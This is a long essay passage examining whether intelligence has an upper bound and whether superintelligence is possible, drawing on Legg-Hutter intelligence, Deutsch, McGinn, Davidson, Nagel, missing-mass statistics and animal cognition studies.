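Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's score can depend on the reference machine. They imagine a world in which the first action leads to either the maximum reward forever or no reward forever, and choose a reference machine that gives this world 99.9% of the weight. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Suitable machines can also bring AIXI's score close to zero (if it plans with a different machine from the one that sets the score) or give nearly the highest possible score to an agent that does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely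 subjective".

These machines are contrived, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural" that would rule them out. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on a standard computer would still require someone to choose the standard computer. Markus Müller tried to avoid the choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate each other, and found that the calculation has no stable answer.

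A related but easier problem is that an AIXI agent with bad starting beliefs may never learn to act well, because it never tries the actions that would correct them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can help. This improves the agent but doesn't determine which weights the score should use.

The objection weakens some comparisons more than others. An agent that does better in nearly all environments will still rank higher under most choices of machine. For agents with different strengths, like A and B, the choice can decide the ranking.

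### Whether all computable worlds should count

Most computable environments are nothing like Earth, so it is unclear why success in them should matter. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for how those environments are weighted.

Genewein and colleagues reply that one could limit the score to tasks of present and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. It would also make the maximum depend partly on people, because they would pick the tasks they care about. That may be fine for deciding what to build, but the score would not rank all possible minds neutrally.

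### Many dimensions and no ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that looking for a single scale of intelligence is a mistake, because intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking. He therefore considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. He rejects the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, humans higher up and AI about to climb past them. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Science has no such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things.

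Kelly also argues that every dimension of intelligence must have a limit, because physical quantities such as temperature and speed do, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But a limit can be far above what humans have reached, as the speed of light is far above the speed of any sprinter. Kelly's own examples also show that humans are below the maximum on at least two dimensions, since squirrels are better at remembering acorns and calculators are better at arithmetic.

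There is some evidence for a single scale among humans. Legg and Hutter describe the psychologist Charles Spearman's finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. But this correlation was found in humans and may not hold for machines.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that anyone can turn it into one number without making arbitrary choices, because there are a vast number of possible goals and environments and no correct way to sort and weight them. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different figure. The dispute over reference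 machines is a mathematical case of the same problem.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far exceed people at some things and fall far below them at others. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier, for example, might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. That mistake would place the classifier low on a single scale of intelligence, even though we don't consider people unintelligent for falling for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on one kind of test does not show that a system is highly intelligent in general.

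Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that savant systems are much more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything. As long as AI has a different architecture from the brain, they say, people will probably keep some advantages. This forecast does not follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions, and it could prove wrong even if no correct scale exists.

### Better on every dimension that matters

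One mind can be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has no single scale. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates this with baseball. Playing center field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league center fielder is plainly better at it than the blogger because each is far better at all of those skills.

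In the toy case, an agent C that earned 0.95, 0.7 and 0.7 would likewise beat both A and B in every environment, so it would rank above them whatever the weights.

Another theorem by Leike and Hutter limits this reply. No agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If two agents ever make different choices, some environment rewards the weaker agent's choice and punishes the other agent forever. "Better on every dimension" therefore has to mean better on every dimension in some chosen list. A commenter on the Princeton post similarly objected that the component skills of a center fielder are well known, but there is no such agreement about intelligence.

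The usual definitions of superintelligence, however, already provide a list, the domains of human activity. Using it requires neither a single scale nor a theory of the components of thought. The list is centred on humans, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to that. But the existence claim is a comparison with humans. A machine that beat the best human teams at everything they do would satisfy it, even if squirrels could still remember the locations of more acorns.

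Kelly's remaining argument is that such a machine is impossible because design always involves trade-offs, and a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones. But the machine only has to outperform people, who face trade-offs too. A phone is worse than the best dedicated camera, but it is a better camera, calculator and map than the ones people carried in 1990. A large system can also contain many specialised parts.

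### How much room there is above human level

Paul Rosenbloom, who has worked for decades on computer models of the mind, raises a different doubt in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023). Rosenbloom treats intelligence as an ideal that real minds approximate. At the simplest of three levels, the ideal is an agent that always chooses the best action given its goals, memories and sensations. A superhuman intelligence would approximate the ideal more closely than humans do. An intelligence explosion would require each generation of machines to improve on the last by a percentage that never shrinks. Rosenbloom thinks it is unclear whether there is enough room above human level for this to happen at all, or to continue for more than a few generations.

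To use invented numbers, if people were at 60% of the ideal and each generation of machines improved by a tenth over the last, the fifth generation would reach about 97%, and the sixth could not improve by another tenth without passing 100%. Any measure with a maximum, including the Legg-Hutter score, limits repeated improvement in the same way.

Rosenbloom raises this as a doubt and does not try to prove that there is little room for improvement. The doubt also counts more against endless exponential growth than against superintelligence, since five generations of improvement might be enough to reach it. Small gains near the top of a scale can also matter a great deal. A system that makes the right decision 99.9% of the time makes a tenth as many mistakes as one that does so 99% of the time.

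### Limits that bind any intelligence

Some limits apply to every mind, however intelligence is measured. Genewein and colleagues list several, and the physical ones are the easiest to calculate.

Landauer's principle sets the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information. This minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature (310 K), it is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can make at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second. Even if the brain worked at this limit, a one-gigawatt power station could support 50 million times as many erasures at the same temperature. Computers could in principle go further by using reversible steps, which erase nothing.

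The other physical limits are even more remote. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound, which limits the information that a finite region with finite energy can hold, is about 2 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits for an object with the size and mass of a human brain. The speed of light matters sooner, because a signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. A mind spread over the planet could not act as one on shorter timescales, though its parts could do a lot of separate processing in that time.

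Computational complexity is a tighter constraint, because the work that some problems require seems to grow exponentially with their size. There are 2<sup>300</sup> ways to set 300 switches. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit and checking one setting per bit, would need about 80 million years to try them all. A better method might avoid most of the search. No one knows whether a fast method always exists when solutions are easy to check, which is the P versus NP problem. Even if one doesn't, the limit applies to the hardest cases, and approximate methods often do well on those that come up in practice.

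Logic sets limits that no amount of hardware can remove. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. These limits would apply to a superintelligence that runs on a computer. They presumably apply to people too, unless the physicist Roger Penrose is right that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can simulate.

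Experiments also take time. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells grow at their own pace, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. If a medical project takes two years of thinking and eight years of waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would still leave the eight years of waiting. To shorten the project further, a machine would have to choose more informative experiments, run more of them at once or replace some with simulations. Kelly accepts that simulations can speed up science, but points out that they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, and that somebody still has to check them against reality.

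Physical limits leave enormous room for improvement on the human brain, but the limits from logic and experiments apply to both people and machines. A machine could be far better than people at mathematics, where it can often check its own work, but only moderately faster at finding out whether a drug is safe over twenty years.

Genewein and colleagues note that these limits do not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. Landauer's principle limits how many bits a machine can erase with a given supply of energy, but the number of erasures needed to find a cure for ageing depends on the best method of looking for one, which nobody knows.

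## Whether anything lies beyond human understanding

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that human understanding is limited only by physics and logic, which limit every mind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans can explain anything that any being could explain. A machine might think faster or remember more than people, but in his view it could not understand anything that people in principle cannot. If he is right, humans are already at the top in this one sense, along with every other being that can explain things.

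If Deutsch is right, quality superintelligence in the strongest sense is impossible, but speed and collective superintelligence are not.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch defines an explanation as an account of what exists, how it behaves, and why. A table of tide times predicts the tides but doesn't explain them, as the theory of gravity does. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes the central passages of the book, and Deutsch defended the same ideas to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch* (2022). The argument has three premises.

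1. A brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. People can add to their speed and memory with whatever technology a faster or larger mind would use.
3. The ability to create explanations is also universal. A being that has it can eventually explain everything that any being can explain, so there are no higher and lower kinds of explainer.

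The first premise is the least controversial. A laptop can play chess or forecast the weather without new parts because it can run either program, and a person with pencil and paper can follow the same instructions very slowly. To support the second, Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I." He also considers whether some thoughts might need a special part of the brain that people lack. He told Patel that any such part would only send signals to the rest of the brain and alter its chemistry, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job.

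The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Deutsch thinks humans made what he calls a jump to universality when they became able to explain things, and he compares this to other such jumps. For example, Roman numerals run out of symbols for very large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number, so no other system can write more of them.

But a system is universal only with respect to something. We cannot write one half in those ten digits without an extra symbol, and no finite string of them gives π exactly. Computers are universal with respect to the computable functions, which mathematicians can define without mentioning any particular computer. Nobody has a comparable definition of everything that any mind could explain. If something counts as explainable only when a human could explain it, humans are universal by definition and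 the claim is empty.

Deutsch himself treats the premise as a conjecture. He writes, "My guess is that every AI is a person: a general-purpose explainer." By "AI" he means roughly what others call AGI. He also grants that other levels of universality could conceivably exist. In another interview, *Deutsch Files III*, he denied having said that the philosopher Karl Popper proves AI cannot be superintelligent.

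The astronomer Martin Rees objects that there may be aspects of reality human brains cannot grasp, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch answers that if Rees means brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference. If Rees means anything else, Deutsch says, he is denying that the world is explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". This inference is hasty, because dogs cannot understand electrons, and electrons are not supernatural. Deutsch can reply that dogs explain nothing, whereas humans explain some things and can therefore explain everything, but that reply restates the third premise.

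Deutsch can consistently want science to solve the deepest mysteries and never run out of them, just as someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually reach any given whole number but never finish. John Horgan, however, sees a contradiction between these wishes in his Scientific American column *Is Science Infinite*. He also predicts that superintelligent machines would be as baffled as people by the riddle of their own existence. That would limit science, but it would not put any mind above the human one.

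Deutsch denies that any machine could understand more than humans can, and he separately rejects imitation as a way to build AGI. He wrote in 2011 that even if chatbots became much better at imitating people, this would not be a path to AI, because imitation comes in degrees and he expects AI to arrive in a jump.

### Whether universality has degrees

Patel gives Deutsch the example of a cat that works out, without having seen another cat do it, that it can open a door by jumping onto the handle. To Patel this looks like guessing and testing on a small scale, and if a cat can have limited creativity, human creativity could be limited too. Deutsch answers that the cat is running a very sophisticated program from its genes, which would lead another cat to do the same thing. He says that telling a story around a campfire takes less sophisticated programming, yet no animal can do it.

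Patel also pointed to differences between people, citing a survey that put 21–24% of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that brain damage can put a person below the threshold, but that in a group that large the cause must be what people have learned and what they want to learn. He also guessed that an ape could have a human mind if someone could rewire its neurons in enough detail, though he thought the experiment would be highly immoral.

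Deutsch's guess that an ape's brain lacks only the right program creates a difficulty for him. If the guess is right, good enough hardware doesn't guarantee understanding, and people might be missing a program too. He therefore has to say that no program is better than the one people already have.

*Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid*, a post by DragonGod on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case about learning. DragonGod suspects that the median human is closer in kind to the best possible superintelligence than to a honeybee. An ant's nervous system may be a universal computer too, but nobody can teach an ant to carry out an arbitrary program, whereas people can learn to do this and invented the idea. DragonGod concludes that there is no higher level to reach beyond universality.

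Several commenters on the post doubt that there is such a jump. Turing proved that universal machines exist, but nobody has proved anything similar about universal learners. One commenter asks whether DragonGod's claim holds for a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and why ten points should matter so much. If the boundary is blurred, some mind could be more of a universal learner than the cleverest human. DragonGod could answer that everyone above a low threshold is universal and that people above it differ only in how fast they learn. That answer would need evidence that slow learners eventually understand whatever faster ones do, but a commenter describes acquaintances who will supposedly never understand decimal points however long they study.

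The fact that nobody can name a concept beyond human grasp does not support DragonGod's position, because nobody could explain such a concept if it existed.

### A computability argument against superintelligence

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued from the theory of computation that growth in computing power will not produce superintelligence. He models thinking beings as systems that interact with the world and change over time. No single program has to generate their successive versions, so in theory they can do more than a Turing machine. These systems form an infinite hierarchy, in which human-level intelligence lies no higher than a class of problems called Σ<sub>2</sub>. He defines superintelligence as any level above the human one.

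A Σ<sub>2</sub> problem asks whether there is some *x* for which a checkable statement is true of every *y*. One example is whether a given program halts on only finitely many inputs. The answer is yes if there is some input size beyond which the program never halts. No ordinary program can answer every question of this kind.

The difficulty of some problems in the class also grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate. The busy beaver problem, which is to find the most steps that a simple Turing machine with *n* internal states can take before it stops, illustrates such growth. The answer is 6 steps for two states, 21 for three, 107 for four and 47,176,870 for five. For six states, the number is too long for anyone to write out. Exponential growth in computing power would soon fall behind, so Wiedermann concludes that it could not lift machines to the next level.

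The conclusion depends heavily on Wiedermann's definition. A machine that used ordinary computation to outperform every team of experts at proving theorems, curing diseases and running companies would be an ASI by the DeepMind definition, but it would not have moved up Wiedermann's hierarchy. Σ<sub>2</sub> is only an upper bound on human intelligence in the model, which does not mean people can solve these problems. If brains are ordinary computers, as Deutsch's first premise implies, people cannot solve even the halting problem in general.

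Wiedermann's hierarchy has levels above humans that more computing power cannot reach, while Deutsch thinks there is no level of understanding above the human one. He told Patel that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They could still understand the law even if they were unable to make some predictions.

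### From "can in principle" to "can"

Deutsch and DragonGod both set aside limits of time and memory when they call humans universal. Deutsch acknowledges this, pointing out that nobody could solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. A problem is *computable* if some program would eventually solve it, and *feasible* only if the program would finish with the time and machinery available.

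Suppose the only way to solve a problem is to try every setting of a row of switches, and each try takes one step.

| Switches | Steps | By hand, one step a second | A billion steps a second | 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2<sup>30</sup> | 34 years | 1 second | A billionth of a second |
| 60 | 2<sup>60</sup> | 37 billion years | 37 years | 1 second |
| 100 | 2<sup>100</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years | 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> years | 40,000 years |

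At a billion steps a second, the search with 100 switches takes nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. It is computable, but nobody will ever finish it that way. The 60-switch row is more useful for comparing minds. Both a person and a machine can do that search in Deutsch's sense, but a person working by hand would need longer than the universe has existed, while a machine as fast as a large supercomputer would finish in about a second.

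More speed also helps less than one might expect. A machine that runs a million times faster can search the settings of only 20 more switches in the same time, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. DragonGod thinks many useful kinds of thinking involve searches like this, and so doubts that superintelligence would be very powerful. This worry is fair for problems with no shortcut. But good chess players do not try every line, and a better mind might find better shortcuts as well as search faster.

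### Whether more speed and memory make a different kind of mind

Deutsch would answer the table by saying that a person can use the supercomputer. But a person can have a computer's answer without understanding it. A commenter on the forum post about Deutsch argues that Einstein's pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason with them. The same commenter recalls being in kindergarten, when a child is already old enough to learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra behind computer circuits. The child could have performed every operation correctly without any idea of what it was for.

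Extending the brain itself might be a better way to defend the second premise. The commenter accepts that someone whose brain slowly merged with faster and larger hardware could come to understand anything. But that person would be far more intelligent than any human alive today, so anyone who defends the second premise this way concedes the existence claim. The enhanced person might also be unable to explain the new ideas to their original self.

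Some people who replied to DragonGod argue that differences of degree are enough to change what a mind can do. One imagines cutting a thinker's rate of mistakes from 5% to 0.000001%. If these are the chances of an error at each step, the thinker would complete a 100-step plan without a mistake about 0.6% of the time at the higher rate, and a million-step plan about 99% of the time at the lower rate. This calculation underestimates people because they check and correct their work, though checking takes time and some plans fail at the first error.

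Another reply uses the example of protein folding. Biologists know the physical forces that fold a protein, but nobody can tell its shape by reading its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold often predicts that shape well. Deutsch could say that biologists understand folding and AlphaFold only calculates, but if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the calculation counts toward intelligence.

A large enough gap in speed and memory is therefore a gap in quality by Bostrom's definition, which is based on what people can do in practice. Deutsch counts no such gap, however large, as one of quality, because he considers what people could do with unlimited time and hardware. Nobody has unlimited time, so Bostrom's definition is the better guide to what a superintelligence could do that people could not.

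### Cognitive closure, problems and mysteries

The philosopher Colin McGinn holds almost the opposite view to Deutsch's. He calls a mind cognitively closed to some property of the world if none of the concepts it can form would let it grasp that property. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, quote this definition and add that the obstacle must lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe is not cognitive closure, because a cleverer creature in the same place could not observe it either.

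Dogs cannot understand the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks that humans, similarly, cannot understand the link between the brain and consciousness, or the answers about free will and the self. He believes that a true scientific theory of consciousness exists but that people cannot reach it. He suggests this is because people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and consciousness does not come from the brain in this way.

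The linguist Noam Chomsky draws a similar line between *problems*, which people have not solved but could, and *mysteries*, which they never can. He calls the existence of such limits a "truism" of biology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor extends the point to every finite mind. He argues that any mind's structure restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

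If Fodor is right, a superintelligence would also have limits on what it could think. Those limits need not match ours, so a machine with a different structure might have thoughts that people cannot have, and lack some that people do have, without being more intelligent overall.

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People might be unable to find the true theory of something, or they might have the theory and be unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn's evidence mostly concerns the second kind. He describes how the head spins when one tries to see how "soggy grey matter" could produce experiences in colour. But physicists can use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions without grasping it intuitively. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on it, said nobody understands it.

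This is a good reply to McGinn, but it does not rule out quality superintelligence. A mind that found quantum mechanics as natural as people find the flight of a ball would understand it in a way physicists do not, and might see consequences they miss.

### Tools, mathematics and other people

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) object in *The end of science* that McGinn and Chomsky focus too much on a single unaided brain. Human eyes cannot detect X-rays, but film can turn them into a visible image. Mathematics does something similar for thought. Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, but mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges. People also divide the work among themselves. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

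Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, would never understand curved space-time. Humans now understand it, even though their brains have hardly changed since. Even intuition can improve with practice. The idea that the Earth moves once seemed absurd, and experts in general relativity gradually acquire a feel for curved space-time.

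The story is a strong argument against inferring the limits of a culture from the limits of a brain. It is weaker evidence that there are no limits at all, because every example of success is something people turned out to be able to reach. If the aliens had also named an idea that humans will never have, nobody on Earth could check whether they were right.

Boudry and colleagues accept that science may slow down. They expect each advance to take more effort than the last, with no point at which progress must stop. This counts against McGinn and in favour of the existence claim. If effort is the only obstacle, a mind with more speed, memory and patience could understand things that people never will, even though people could understand them in principle.

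They also require anyone who calls something a mystery to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, could help. McGinn would need to know a great deal about consciousness to show this, yet he says that people cannot understand it. But Deutsch's task is equally hard, because he must show that some combination of tools would work in every case.

AI may become one of these tools. If a machine discovers a theory and people learn it, as grandmasters have learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, human understanding grows. If the machine supplies reliable answers that nobody can understand, people gain an ability without the understanding that Deutsch says is always within their reach.

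### Thought that nobody could interpret

McGinn's mysteries are particular theories that a human mind cannot reach. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked whether an entire way of thinking could be beyond us, and argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we could have no grounds for saying that one is.

Suppose that creatures on another planet make noises that nobody can translate. To call the noises a language, an observer would need evidence that they express beliefs or wishes. But working out what a creature believes already involves interpreting it, and an interpreter can't begin without assuming that the creature is right about most things. Any evidence that the noises mean something is therefore also evidence that people can translate some of them, so if people can translate none, they have no reason to think the noises are a language.

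Davidson also considers a case in which people can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people cannot translate Plutonian. The Saturnians could then tell us that the Plutonians have thoughts we cannot express. Davidson replies that we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly. The same doubt would arise if one AI told us that another had ideas beyond human understanding.

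The argument gives people good reason not to attribute thought to something they can't make sense of at all. But it doesn't show that no such thought exists, unless thought has to be recognisable to humans. Davidson comes close to supplying that premise when he argues that we have no idea what it is for a language to be true apart from being able to translate it.

Thomas Nagel argues against this step in chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people whose minds never develop past the level of a nine-year-old. They can talk and know many things, but they cannot understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem. The rest of us can truly say that there are things these people cannot conceive of. If the rest of us had never existed, Maxwell's equations would still describe the world, and these people would still be unable to understand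 them. If one of them argued that a reality beyond their concepts made no sense, he would be wrong. Nagel then imagines beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that of the nine-year-olds, and supposes that they too had never existed.

Nagel shows that the claim "there are things we can never conceive of" makes sense and could be true even if nobody could ever give an example, but he does not show that it is true. His story also assumes that some minds can understand some things but never others, which Deutsch thinks is impossible. Deutsch would presumably say that a nine-year-old with unlimited time and a strong enough wish to learn would eventually understand Maxwell's equations.

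The nine-year-olds in Nagel's story speak a language that translates into part of ours, so their thought is not wholly alien. The story therefore fits a mind that people can interpret well enough to recognise as a mind but cannot fully understand. A superintelligence that people had built and could talk to would probably be like this.

Davidson's argument matters less if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. A chess program that always wins is good at chess whether or not anyone can follow its reasons, and people can tell because they know what counts as winning. If a system has its own goals, an observer first has to work out what they are. Davidson's difficulty then returns, because nobody could tell how well the system was achieving its goals without being able to identify them.

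## Whether past discoveries are evidence of intelligence we do not perceive

Nagel's nine-year-olds show that an understanding greater than ours could exist without anyone knowing about it. A common informal argument tries to go further by appealing to history. For most of the past, nobody knew about bacteria, X-rays or infrared light, although they all existed. By analogy, perhaps some intelligence exists today that we don't know about.

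### The appeal to discovery

In steps, the argument runs like this.

1. People have repeatedly discovered real things that they had not perceived before.
2. Intelligence may be another thing that people perceive only in part.
3. Therefore there may be intelligence beyond what people perceive.

Premise 1 is true, and premise 2 is plausible, since people mostly recognise intelligence by looking for behaviour like their own. The trouble is the word "may" in the conclusion, which can cover three different claims:

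- unperceived intelligence is possible;
- unperceived intelligence probably exists;
- some unperceived intelligence is greater than ours.

Past discoveries support the claim that intelligence we do not perceive is possible, which hardly anyone denies. Showing that it is probable requires an estimate of how much remains undiscovered. Showing that a greater intelligence exists also requires a reason to think that what remains undiscovered ranks higher than what is known. For example, the discovery of bacteria revealed an enormous number of unknown living things, but none of them was larger than a whale.

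Only this last claim would show that humans are not the limit. None of the three bears on how people should build a superintelligence.

### Unconceived alternatives

The most developed argument from past failures of imagination comes from the philosophy of science. Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding our grasp*, argues that scientists have routinely failed to think of theories that were as well supported as the ones they accepted. For example, the evidence about gravity available in 1800 fitted general relativity at least as well as Newton's theory, but nobody thought of general relativity for more than a century. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably have similar alternatives that nobody has thought of.

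Stanford challenges eliminative inference, which reaches a conclusion by ruling out all its competitors. A detective who has cleared every suspect but one can be confident of that suspect's guilt only if the list of suspects was complete. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, traces this worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

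Concluding that humans are the upper bound because every other known mind is weaker is also an eliminative inference. Stanford's history is a good reason to doubt that the list of minds is complete, but not to think that the missing ones are stronger. As Votsis explains in a review of the book, Stanford's alternatives are theories that the available evidence supports about equally well. Some later proved better than the accepted theory, but scientists learned this by testing them, not from the fact that everyone had overlooked them.

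Stanford's conclusion is also disputed. Chakravartty (2016) replies that a more selective realism, committed only to certain parts of a theory, may escape the problem. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, defends the objection that the scientific community as a whole will not necessarily miss an alternative that individual scientists miss. This objection matters for intelligence because psychologists, biologists and computer scientists now look for it in very different places.

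### How often the next observation is something new

Statistics offers an actual number for how much remains unseen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good began work on the problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind that nobody has seen yet:

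chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If a naturalist collects 1,000 beetles and 20 species turn up only once, the chance that the next beetle will belong to a new species is about 20/1,000, or 2%. This estimate comes from treating each beetle in turn as the last one collected. That beetle would have belonged to a new species only if no other beetle in the collection shared its species, which is true of exactly 20 beetles.

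The estimate can be good even for a small sample, but a small change in the sample can shift it considerably. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) consider 15 answers a language model gave when asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers fell into six groups, three of which contained a single answer, so the estimated chance of a new answer was 3/15, or 20%. In their model of the example, the true figure was 21%. One more single answer among the 15 would have raised the estimate to 27%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 13%. A related method for predicting how many new kinds will turn up works well until the sample has doubled, but can become unstable after that. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible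 distribution.

This method seems hard to apply to minds because it treats observations as independent draws from one population. All the animals people have studied share ancestors on one planet, so they are not independent, and a machine designed next year would not be drawn from that population.

A worse problem is that any intelligence people fail to recognise would be missing from every sample of discoveries, however large. Similarly, the catch from a fishing net with holes five centimetres wide can help to estimate how often the next haul will bring up a new species, but it gives no information about fish small enough to swim through.

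The formula also leaves out rank. The estimated chance of finding a new species of beetle would be 2% whether that species was bigger or smaller than all the others. The chance of a new record size has to be calculated separately. If 1,001 beetles arrive in random order and no two are the same size, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the last one is the largest is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In this example, a new species is about 20 times as likely as a new record size.

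*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) similarly shows that new minds are possible, but not that they are more intelligent. It treats minds as programs and proves that there are infinitely many possible ones, of which human minds are a tiny subset. The proof starts with a mind that has a favourite number and copies it endlessly, raising the number by one each time, which makes each copy different but no more intelligent. Another version adds a longer and longer delay after each step of the mind's computation, producing an infinite series of minds that are all slower than the first.

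Yampolskiy also points out that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so there must be minds with many more states, which no human could fully understand. This is a better argument, but a mind could have more states because it stores more trivia.

### An elephant that would not use a stick

Real cases of overlooked ability are more informative than a count of possible minds. Elephants have large brains and complicated social lives, but they had done badly in tests of insight, which usually means solving a problem suddenly, without trial and error. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) suspected the tests were at fault.

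The researchers worked with three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. In the first test, they put fruit out of reach beyond some bars and supplied bamboo sticks. None of the elephants tried to reach the fruit with a stick, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves and hit the walls.

The researchers then hung fruit overhead in the yard and again supplied sticks, but added something to stand on. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, had a large plastic cube, and the two adult females had an aluminium tub. Kandula failed for six sessions. In the seventh he rolled the cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and reached up. He later fetched the cube when it was out of sight from the yard's entrance, and when the researchers took it away he used a tractor tyre, and then a ball, instead. The females never tried to move the tub in 28 sessions.

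Foerder and colleagues think earlier researchers treated the trunk too much like a hand. An elephant also uses its trunk to find food by smell and touch, and when the trunk holds a stick, its tip curls back and may close. This could explain why even Kandula ignored the sticks. It doesn't explain why the two females failed the fairer test with the tub, which revealed the ability only in Kandula. They may have lacked the ability, the motivation, or a test that suited them.

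Researchers have run into the same difficulty more recently. In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, elephants could be sure of catching a reward only by covering both ends of a forked tube. One learned to do this fairly consistently after much experience. Overall, the elephants performed about as well as two-year-old children. The researchers did not rule out that the animals understood the problem but did not know how to act on it. The scooping movement may also have been awkward for a trunk.

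What counts as a discovery also depends on how researchers define insight. The review *The irreconcilability of insight* shows that some researchers require a sudden new solution, while others describe insight as a spontaneous combination of behaviours the animal has already learned. Kandula had learned to stand on a tub and had pushed objects around, so his solution fits the second description at least as well as the first.

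Kandula's success supports premise 2 of the appeal to discovery, because people had missed an ability by testing for it in a way that suited primates. But Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees had already moved boxes to reach bananas in the early twentieth century, and a small child can do it too. The discovery raised the estimate of what elephants can do, but that estimate is still far below the human level.

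### The chimpanzee who seemed to have a better memory

The chimpanzee Ayumu seemed to outperform people at a memory task that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numbers. Ayumu was right about 79% of the time, and none of nine humans came close. According to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, students did about as well as Ayumu when the numerals stayed up for longer, but fell to about 40% at the shortest exposure, while Ayumu's score hardly changed.

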